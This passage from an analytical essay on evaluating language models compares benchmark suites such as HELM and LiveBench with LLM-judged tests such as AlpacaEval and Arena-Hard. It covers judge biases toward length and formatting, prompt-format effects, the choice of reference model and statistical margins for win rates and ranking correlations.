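| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, had the weakest preference for Markdown, so newer judges are not necessarily more neutral. Two human annotators who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs.

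The preference for length varied more. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts in 50, which could be chance, but Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured padding. Switching judges may therefore change the size of the length bias. When the shorter answer was instead the longer one cut off early, all five judges preferred the complete answer, in 88% to 100% of cases.

Stronger judges seem to be less biased, but they still have some bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much a fixed piece of harmless padding swayed eight judges. The bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for MiniMax's much stronger models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still highly susceptible to several of them.

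Pairs with equal content can show that style breaks ties, but not that a judge would choose a well-formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this by having a panel of judges grade the reasoning behind investment decisions. Ordinary explanations averaged 4.35, those with wrong reasoning 1.44, and correct but terse ones 1.54.

So judges can lower scores sharply when the whole argument is wrong. This suggests that Feuer and colleagues' 13% loss was small partly because so little of each answer was wrong. But the penalty for terse explanations was almost as large, which is worrying. The study could not determine whether that penalty was for the style or for the points that the terse explanations left out.

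Judges still have trouble with smaller errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes an experiment that added increasing amounts of factual error to answers. The judges' scores tracked the amount of error less reliably than scores from more explicit methods, such as splitting an answer into sentences and checking each one.

Style can also modestly affect a final selection. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), researchers rewrote 600 research ideas in different styles and had judges rank them again. The rewriting changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty.

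I think these studies support a narrower claim than the title of Feuer and colleagues' paper. Judges detect when an answer is wrong throughout, but they can miss a single error, and formatting often decides between answers that are otherwise alike. These weaknesses are most likely to mislead a developer comparing two similar models.

### Telling the judge what to value

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to put accuracy first. Yorke (2026) tried this in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, with GPT-4.1 judging the same 500 pairs of answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini each time. The new instructions changed the average score by only half a point, but the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts. When Yorke repeated a run with identical instructions, about 20% of outcomes changed, so the new instructions account for roughly 7 percentage points.

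This result leaves open whether the instruction worked. The two models may have been about equally accurate, and without correct answers to compare against, nobody can tell whether the changed verdicts were better. A developer therefore can't assume that such an instruction has fixed the problem.

A change in the output format had a larger effect. When Yorke asked for the verdict without any reasoning, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by about 4 points. That prompt also dropped the instructions to write a model answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

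Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested more directly whether judges follow a changed criterion. They asked 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe under a written definition, then changed the definition in two ways. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services.

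On a set of 779 examples in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the original definition made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests they had been relying on standards from their training.

The researchers then kept the same rules but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, and the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges could evidently apply the rules, but did so less when the task was about safety. They could also use new facts. Explanations of recent slang and events raised their F1 score by an average of 0.06 on requests that depended on that knowledge.

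A company with its own safety policy should therefore test a judge on cases where that policy differs from the usual one. The result may not extend to criteria such as good writing, because AI companies train their models especially hard on safety. Alloula and colleagues also had judges classify single requests rather than choose between two answers.

The wording of the judge's prompt matters much less when the prompt includes the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions with the correct answers provided. The judges classified 96.5% of the answers correctly on average, and neither more detailed prompts nor less reasoning changed their accuracy much.

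Detailed prompts did change the kind of mistakes the judges made. The share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. But a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors in 600 answers, so the drop amounts to about six answers.

The accuracy figure may be somewhat too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the judging setups gave the same verdict, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff took that verdict as the truth. A mistake shared by nearly all the setups would therefore have counted as correct.

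### Changing the prompt in a suite

Scoring against an answer key doesn't depend on an answer's length or tone, but the form of the question can still change a suite's results. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most plausible of four endings to a short description. HELM's software can present this task in two ways. It can show the model one ending at a time and select the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, or it can list all four together and ask for a letter.

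Liang and colleagues found that Meta's OPT (175B) scored 79.1% when they presented the endings separately and 30.2% when they presented them together. Guessing would give 25%. Depending on how the endings were presented, the model therefore appeared either to be one of the better ones or to have learned almost nothing about everyday events.

A likely explanation is that OPT had no training in following requests. When it is shown one ending at a time, it only has to predict text, which it was trained to do. The exam format also requires it to match the right ending to a letter. The score of 30.2% would then reflect its ability to take multiple-choice exams more than its common sense.

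This weakens HELM's main argument for fairness, which is that every model gets the same prompts, because the same prompt can suit one model and handicap another. If a second model scored 70% with separate endings and 75% with the exam format, OPT would win by 9 points with separate endings and lose by 45 with the exam format, even though both models got the same prompts in each comparison.

Letting each model use its best format would solve this problem, but the score would then depend on how many formats someone had tried, and a company would probably try more of them for its own model. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no common standard existed for evaluating language models.

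Later experiments found large effects in other models. Feuer and colleagues ran small models on LiveBench, a suite with answer keys, using different *chat templates*, the markup that separates a user's request from the model's reply. One version of Llama 3 8B averaged 22.8 with one template and 12.5 with another. A second version's average fell from 24.1 to 18.8. Its data analysis score dropped from 33.3 to 3.3 while its mathematics score rose from 17.4 to 20.3, which looks more like trouble with particular answer formats than a general loss of ability. Yorke also cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to prompt format changed benchmark accuracy by tens of points.

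Today's models are probably less sensitive to format, since their developers train them extensively to follow instructions. The ten models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested in 2026 coped well with prompts of very different length and detail when checking answers against a key. But checking an answer against a key is easier than solving the problem, so we can't tell from this result how much a change of format would affect their scores on a difficult suite.

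### How the two weaknesses compare

The two largest effects here are similar in size, at 41 points for GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval and 49 points for OPT on HellaSwag, but they have different causes. In a suite, the prompt changes what the model answers. OPT picked the wrong letters, and would do so in any product that used the same format, but that score doesn't measure its common sense. With a judge, the error is in the scoring, because two answers that contain the same information can get different scores because of how they look.

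The problem in a suite is easier to fix. An evaluator can run several formats and report the range, or a developer can use the format of the actual product. Running several formats takes more computing time, but the answer key stays the same. To correct a judge, an evaluator must decide how much style should count, which depends on the product. Headings may help someone reading a long answer on a screen, but they are useless in a voice assistant.

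Model makers can also exploit both weaknesses. A company can train its model to write long, well-formatted answers and score higher on every judged evaluation that rewards them. It can't change the prompts in an independently run suite, but it can train its model for their format or publish its own results using a more favourable format.

The comparison determines which weakness matters more. Models from different companies may respond very differently to the same prompt format, so a developer choosing between them should be especially careful with suite scores from a single format. Two checkpoints of one model will often respond to the format similarly, but their answers may differ in length and layout because further training often changes both. Before accepting a higher win rate as an improvement, a developer should check whether the new checkpoint has just started writing longer answers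 or using more headings and lists.

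## Studies that repeat a measurement with other questions, models or judges

If a model has a 50% win rate on AlpacaEval, another 805 instructions of the same kind would give a slightly different result. A different reference model or judge might also change it, and in a suite, a model's rank can depend on which other models are in the table. Simple arithmetic predicts the effect of changing the questions fairly well, but measuring the effects of the other changes requires repeating the evaluation.

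### How much the choice of questions matters

If every verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate *w* (written as a fraction) on *n* instructions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

If a test were repeated with other instructions of the same kind, about 95% of the results would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the long-run win rate. For a win rate near 50%, that margin is 3.5 percentage points either way on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and 4.4 points on Arena-Hard's 500. Halving the margin takes four times as many instructions. AlpacaEval averages probabilities, which vary no more than whole wins and losses with the same average, so its margin is at most 3.5 points. Arena-Hard's judge compares each pair of answers twice, but this doesn't make the result as precise as one from 1,000 prompts, because both verdicts concern the same two answers.

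When two models answer the same questions, they share part of this error. If a set happens to contain many difficult coding tasks, both models may score lower than usual, and the gap between them may hardly change. With standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation *r* between the two models' results, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2}{n}}$$

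For two models that each win about half their comparisons on 805 instructions, this gives:

| Correlation between the models' results | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 (as with two separate sets of questions) | 4.9 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| 0.8 | 2.2 points |

A prompt provides no evidence about which of two models is better if the judge gives both a clear win over the reference model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated how many prompts a developer needs if the only prompts that count are those on which the two models get different verdicts. With the numbers of prompts below, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the better model.

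| Split of the differing verdicts | Differing verdicts needed | Total prompts if 61% differ | Total prompts if 45% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65 to 35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |

The shares of 61% and 45% come from the best and worst reference models tested. The newer version of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, which is plenty for a 60–40 split but too few for 55–45, even with the best reference model. At the average share of 54%, a test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the simpler test.

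### Testing on fewer questions

A developer who only wants to know roughly where a model stands can use far fewer questions. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) studied this on HELM. Its measure, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), quantifies how much a design decision, such as the number of questions per scenario, affects the reliability of the results. It relies on repeating the random part of the decision many times. For example, an evaluator can draw many sets of 100 questions, rank the models on each set and check how closely the rankings agree.

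"Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models" found that a fraction of HELM's questions could produce the right ranking. It then proposed testing every model on a few questions and using more only for models that seem to be near the top, where the exact order matters most. This procedure often cut computation by a factor of 100 or more with little loss of reliability. A hundredfold reduction would have lowered the cost of running J1-Jumbo, the most expensive model in the 2022 evaluation, from $10,926 to about $109. But a test that ranks a model approximately right may still have too few questions to distinguish it from models with similar scores.

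A small set of questions can also mislead if it is unusually easy or hard. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, the research behind HELM's method of choosing informative questions, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) address this by taking each question's difficulty into account when scoring models. Estimating difficulty normally requires answers from many models, which is expensive whenever someone adds questions, so they trained a model to predict difficulty from a question's text. This "amortizes" the cost because answers collected once also help with later questions. In experiments with 172 models and 22 datasets, their approach was more reliable and efficient than averaging scores on a random subset of questions.

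Using fewer prompts harms an evaluation more when the judge compares each model with one fixed reference model than when it compares every pair of models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. When the judge compared every pair, average agreement barely depended on the number of prompts, though results varied more with small samples. With a single reference model, average agreement rose as they added prompts and matched that of the all-pairs method at around 600.

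### How another model can change the leader

Perlitz and colleagues also found that removing a low-ranked model from HELM could change which model came first. This can happen because a model's mean win rate depends on how many of the other models it beats. Suppose three models finish in the order A, B, C in three scenarios and B, C, A in the other two. B has the highest mean win rate, at 70% to A's 60%, but if C is removed, A comes first because it beats B in three of the five scenarios.

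| Model | Scenarios 1 to 3 | Scenarios 4 and 5 | Mean win rate | Mean win rate without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Third | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | Second | First | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | Third | Second | 0.2 | – |

B leads while C is in the table, because B beats C in all five scenarios and A beats C in only three. Without C, A leads because it beats B in three of the five scenarios, even though no model's score in any scenario has changed.

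A developer choosing between models A and B has no reason to let model C affect the decision, so it makes sense to recalculate mean win rates using only the models under consideration. HELM Capabilities avoids the problem by using a mean score instead. Adding a model to AlpacaEval doesn't change the existing win rates either, but they all depend on one reference model.

### Changing the reference model

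Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on Arena-Hard's 750 newer prompts. They compared each ranking with the one from judging all pairs of models, and with Chatbot Arena's. These are the Kendall's taus for some of the reference models, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Reference model | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
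| Gemma 3 27B | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| o3 Mini | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the set and the worst reference by both standards. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts were little help in comparing the others. Very weak reference models have a similar problem, because nearly every model beats them.

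A short calculation shows why a reference model in the middle works best. Suppose the judge only records wins and losses, and the reference model beats a share *q* of the other models on a prompt. Two models chosen at random then get different verdicts with a probability of about

$$2q(1-q)$$

This is 50% when *q* is 0.5, but only 18% when *q* is 0.9. In the study, the share was 45% with o3 and 61% with o3 Mini, which was possible because the judge chose among five verdicts.

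The share of differing verdicts explained about 59% of the variation in how well the reference models reproduced the all-pairs ranking, so it is a useful but incomplete guide. Agreement with Chatbot Arena was less closely related to this share. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this set, scored 0.45 on that agreement, almost as high as the much stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.47.

These results are evidence against using GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model in AlpacaEval 2.0. It was the strongest model on the March 2024 leaderboard, and the strongest model tends to make a poor reference. As newer models overtake a fixed reference model, its rank drops towards the middle and then to the bottom, so it becomes more useful and then less useful. Replacing it restores the test's ability to separate models, but the new win rates can't be compared with the old ones. The newer version of Arena-Hard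 uses o3 Mini, which had the highest share of differing verdicts in the study, as the reference for its 500 hard prompts.

A developer can check a reference model using few prompts. With at least eight models and only ten prompts, estimates of the share of differing verdicts had a correlation above 0.91 with the results on all 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair directly when there are three models or fewer. Comparing three models this way involves three pairs, so it takes no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside reference model.

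### Preferences that go in circles

Ranking models by their results against one reference model works best if the judge's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested for transitivity using AlpacaEval's instructions.

When GPT-4 Turbo compared three models of similar quality, its preferences were not transitive on 8.5% of instructions (for example, it preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A). The rate was 4% when the three models clearly differed in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were not transitive on 21% to 23% of instructions, whichever models it compared. That is not much better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict.

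One cause of circular preferences is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular place. When the answers were swapped, GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were sometimes circular even when the order of the answers made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs of answers, as in rock-paper-scissors.

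When the researchers averaged over all the instructions and showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, no three of the 20 models formed a circle in which each beat the next. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time.

These differences changed the rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference, only four kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models kept their position from one ranking to another.

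Counting the models that change position overstates how much the ranking changes. If one model moves up ten places, ten others each move down one. Models with nearly equal win rates can also swap places by chance. Some changes would occur even with a perfectly transitive judge, because a model can beat the reference model more often than a rival does and still lose to that rival in a direct comparison.

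When both methods corrected for length, comparing all pairs of models modestly improved agreement with Arena's style-adjusted ranking, raising the Spearman correlation from 0.950 to 0.964 and Kendall's tau from 0.821 to 0.863. Correcting for length made a much larger difference, raising AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation from 0.814 to 0.950, so it is the better first step for a developer with a limited budget.

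Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that matches each new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 100 then takes 7 matches instead of 99. The tournament's rankings agreed with Arena's almost as well as those from comparing all pairs.

### Changing the judge

AlpacaEval's developers ran a small test of whether the judge affects the ranking. Three judges compared the answers of four models with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model. The reference model scores 50% by definition, and Dubois and colleagues reported these win rates, in percent, for the other four:

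| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges put the five models in the same order. One judge, Mistral Large, showed signs of *self-preference*, a tendency to favour its own answers. It placed itself only 2 points behind Claude 3 Opus, while the other two judges put it 8 and 15 points behind. It still ranked two other models above itself.

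The win rates changed much more than the order of the models. Mistral Large scored 28.2% with one judge and 45.5% with another. A team that switched judges between two checkpoints could mistake a change of this size for a big improvement in the model.

Five models that differ so much in quality are an easy test. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' larger experiment, five judges each compared all pairs of the 22 models. Kendall's tau between their rankings and Chatbot Arena's ranged from 0.33 for Qwen3 8B to 0.51 for GPT-OSS 120B, so the choice of judge affected the order. The reference model mattered at least as much. Depending on the judge, tau differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst reference models.

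A judge can also give highly repeatable verdicts and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of answer pairs with known labels: MT-Bench pairs with expert preferences, JudgeBench pairs with one objectively correct answer, and RewardBench pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To measure repeatability, they had most judges assess the same MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times.

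| Judge | Repeatability on MT-Bench (1 is perfect) | Position bias (0 is none) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 |

Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable judge, but it was also the most biased. A score of 0.192 means it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both. Running it again would give almost the same verdicts, so repetition would not reveal the bias, but swapping the two answers does.

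On average, the order of the answers also mattered more when they were harder to judge. Swapping them changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The share rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell from 4% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A judge that does well on one kind of test may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th and 5th. The MT-Bench ranks alone mean little, because all the kappas fell between 0.38 and 0.51 and judges with adjacent ranks differed by less than 0.01 on average. On JudgeBench the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so Llama's 0.28 is a weakness that a developer would not have suspected from its MT-Bench result.

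Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If chance agreement across the three possible verdicts were one third, raw agreement of 83% would give a kappa of about 0.75, but the judges with that level of agreement had kappas of about 0.45. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the raw figures leave out pairs that the human experts called ties.

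The researchers found almost no length bias. The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between answers was at most about 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured padded answers. The researchers used a single judging prompt and caution against assuming that the result holds for other prompts.

These results concern single pairs of answers, so they don't contradict AlpacaEval's small test of rankings. A developer replacing a judge should check both the individual judgments and the rankings.

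### Judging whether an answer is safe

Judges disagree more when they have to decide what counts as safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o mini's replies to requests. One group of 300 requests involved advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people, and another group of 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

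They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance like kappa but works with more than two raters. These are the results in English:

| Question | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the reply safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is the reply helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
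| Does it include warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |

The judges agreed on whether advice was safe no more often than chance would predict. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, may account for much of this. It called most of the replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. If the other five judges had called every reply safe, one judge calling 79% of them unsafe would have been enough to lower raw agreement to 73.8%. Replacing another judge with Haiku could therefore make a model look far more dangerous, even though its replies were the same.

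Agreement was higher on violence and crime, partly because GPT-4o mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers, which are easy to recognise.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also rewrote the advice in ten ways, changing features such as tone, length and structure. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on different versions of the same reply agreed 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. Some of the differences in verdict may be reasonable, because the rewrites included more confident and more cautious versions, and overconfident financial advice can be less safe. The study has no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge was right. A company that uses a judge for safety should write down whether, for example, a bare estimate of someone's credit score is acceptable, then check the judge's verdicts on such cases.

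### When a company retires a judge

After a company retires a closed model used as a judge, its old scores can still be used to compare the models it assessed, but it can't score new ones. Lushtaku and colleagues list m-Arena-Hard, a translation of Arena-Hard into 23 languages, among the evaluations that relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI was retiring. Losing the reference model matters less, because its saved answers can be reused.

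A company can also update a hosted model without changing its name, which is harder to notice. If that model is the judge, the same checkpoint might get different win rates in March and June. Lushtaku and colleagues favour judges with downloadable weights for this reason, and their software records the settings and software versions for each run. Some variation still remains, because graphics processors don't always produce exactly the same results.

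If the leaderboard has kept every model's answers, the simplest solution is to have a new judge assess them all again. For 100 models on AlpacaEval, that means 80,500 comparisons, which would cost about $31 at the price Lushtaku and colleagues paid with GPT-5.4 nano. The new judge may rank the models differently, so a team that knows its judge will soon be withdrawn should run both judges on the same answers while both are available. It can then see which differences come from the judge before it uses the new one to compare checkpoints.

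## Comparisons of the rankings that the two methods give

Suites and judged evaluations mostly agree about which models are strong and which are weak, but they often order models of similar quality differently. There seems to be no published comparison of HELM's ranking with AlpacaEval's, so the evidence comes from comparing similar tests that have answer keys with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

HELM and AlpacaEval rank GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in opposite orders. GPT-4 finished ahead on HELM Lite, where GPT-4 Turbo lost marks under strict format rules, but the June 2023 version of GPT-4 lost clearly to GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval has no such rules, and its judge is GPT-4 Turbo, which may favour its own answers.

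### Eight leading models

Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on two suites, HELM and LiveBench, with their scores on Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. The 95% intervals below are based on the number of models.

| Pair of benchmarks | Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
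| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The two suites agree closely, as do the judge and the human voters, while a suite and a judge agree least. But eight models are very few. To calculate an interval, a statistician converts the correlation *r* to another scale, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts the two ends back:

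$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With *n* = 8, the margin is 0.88. A correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.42 on this scale, so the interval runs from −0.45 to 1.30, or from −0.42 to 0.86 when converted back to correlations. The true correlation between HELM and Arena-Hard could therefore be strongly positive, zero or negative.

The differences between the correlations are better supported than the intervals suggest, because all six correlations come from the same eight models. Williams's test compares two correlations that share a variable. It gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between HELM's correlations with LiveBench and with Arena-Hard, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for a difference between Arena-Hard's correlations with Chatbot Arena and with HELM, where the p-value is about 0.09. The test assumes a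 random sample of models, but these eight came from a list of top performers.

Random error in the scores also lowers correlations, but probably not enough to explain the correlation of 0.40 between HELM and Arena-Hard. A benchmark's reliability is the correlation between its scores and those from a repeat with fresh questions. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, their correlation equals the square root of the product of their reliabilities. HELM's correlation of 0.94 with LiveBench therefore requires a reliability of at least 0.94², or 0.88. By the same reasoning, Arena-Hard's reliability must be at least 0.81², or 0.66. If HELM and Arena-Hard measured the same thing, their correlation would be at least 0.94 × 0.81, or about 0.76. The lower observed correlation suggests that they measure partly different things, although all these figures are uncertain because they come from a sample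 of eight.

### A wider range of models

In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) report much closer agreement. They tested 40 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview, on 18 tasks with answer keys. LiveBench's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena's and 0.88 with Arena-Hard's, whereas the correlations in Feuer and colleagues' table were 0.65 and 0.51. Three researchers worked on both papers.

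The range of models can explain the difference. If the relationship between two benchmarks is linear with even scatter, restricting the comparison to a narrower group of models lowers the correlation from *r* to

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where *u* is the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group divided by that in the full group. On LiveBench, the top eight of the 40 models have a standard deviation of 3.3 points and the full set has 11.5, so *u* is 0.29. The formula then lowers 0.91 to 0.54 and 0.88 to 0.47, slightly below the correlations that Feuer and colleagues found. Their eight models may differ from LiveBench's top eight, so this is only a rough check. Still, one underlying relationship could have produced both sets of results. A developer choosing among leading models should expect agreement nearer to 0.5 than to 0.9.

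However, HELM and LiveBench still agreed at 0.94 over the narrower range. Their rankings apparently reflected similar small differences among those eight models, which Arena-Hard's ranking did not.

A few models in White and colleagues' comparison did not follow the general trend. Two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did substantially better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench, which the researchers attribute to Arena-Hard's GPT-4 judge. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on Chatbot Arena than on LiveBench, perhaps because people liked the style of their answers.

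### Marking questions that the judge cannot solve

White and colleagues also tested whether a judge can mark hard questions without an answer key. GPT-4 Turbo marked its own answers and Claude 3 Opus's as correct or incorrect on three mathematics competitions and a set of zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who likes what. The table gives the share of answers marked correct, in percent:

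| Test | GPT-4 Turbo: answer key | GPT-4 Turbo: judge | Claude 3 Opus: answer key | Claude 3 Opus: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC12 | 54 | 64 | 56 | 43 |
| AIME | 14 | 36 | 7 | 17 |
| SMC | 71 | 59 | 59 | 53 |
| Zebra puzzles | 38 | 68 | 34 | 52 |

The judge was wrong about 10% to 46% of individual answers, and on zebra puzzles it did little better than chance. On AMC12, Claude was two points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo when graded with the answer key, but 21 points behind when graded by the judge. GPT-4 Turbo's lead was larger under the judge than under the answer key on AIME and the zebra puzzles, and smaller on SMC.

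This could mean that GPT-4 Turbo prefers its own answers, but it could equally be making the same mistakes when it marks its answers as when it writes them. The tests were also short. The scores are consistent with only 29 AIME problems and 17 SMC problems, and two points on AMC12 equal one question.

White and colleagues call the test preliminary, and newer models can solve many more such problems. But grading is still unreliable on any question that is too hard for the current judge. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard may therefore reward a convincing wrong answer on the hardest requests, where leading models are most likely to differ.

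### How the choice of benchmarks and models changes the verdict

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied how researchers check one benchmark against another. They collected results for over 200 models on dozens of benchmarks, but left out HELM because it had too few models in common with the others. They calculated Kendall's tau for pairs of benchmarks, using 20 randomly chosen models for each:

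| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| AGIEval | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | – | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The first four rows are tests with answer keys. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard is a suite of six tests, so AlpacaEval's tau of 0.63 with it is probably the closest to a direct comparison of the two methods. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.63 means that the two rankings put about 82% of pairs of models in the same order.

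AlpacaEval's average tau with the four tests is 0.67, and the four tests' average with each other is 0.79. The gap is modest, especially as the leaderboard includes MMLU. AlpacaEval also agrees better with MMLU's exam questions than with MT-Bench, which uses a judge as AlpacaEval does. Tests that use the same method therefore do not always agree most closely with each other.

The choice of benchmark can change a researcher's conclusion about how well exam scores track human preferences. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human preference, has a tau of 0.76 with MMLU but only 0.36 with the Open LLM Leaderboard.

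The selection of models matters just as much. Across random selections of a few models, tau had a standard deviation of up to about 0.25. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. Among models next to each other in a ranking, average tau was around 0.3 near the top and below 0.2 in the middle. A tau of 0.2 means that two benchmarks put only 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The ten-model example showed the same pattern, as swapping neighbours barely changed the overall correlation.

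The correlation measure can also change the verdict. Across many pairs of benchmarks, Perlitz and colleagues found that

$$\text{Pearson} \approx 0.86 \times \text{Kendall's tau} + 0.21$$

A tau of 0.63 therefore corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.75. A researcher who counts anything above 0.7 as agreement would conclude that the two benchmarks agree when using Pearson but not when using tau. By the same formula, Feuer and colleagues' correlation of 0.40 between HELM and Arena-Hard corresponds to a tau of about 0.22, which means that the two put only about 61% of pairs of models in the same order.

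Perlitz and colleagues recommend a procedure to make such comparisons more stable:

1. Combine several suitable benchmarks into one standard by averaging each model's win rates.
2. Use at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of quality.
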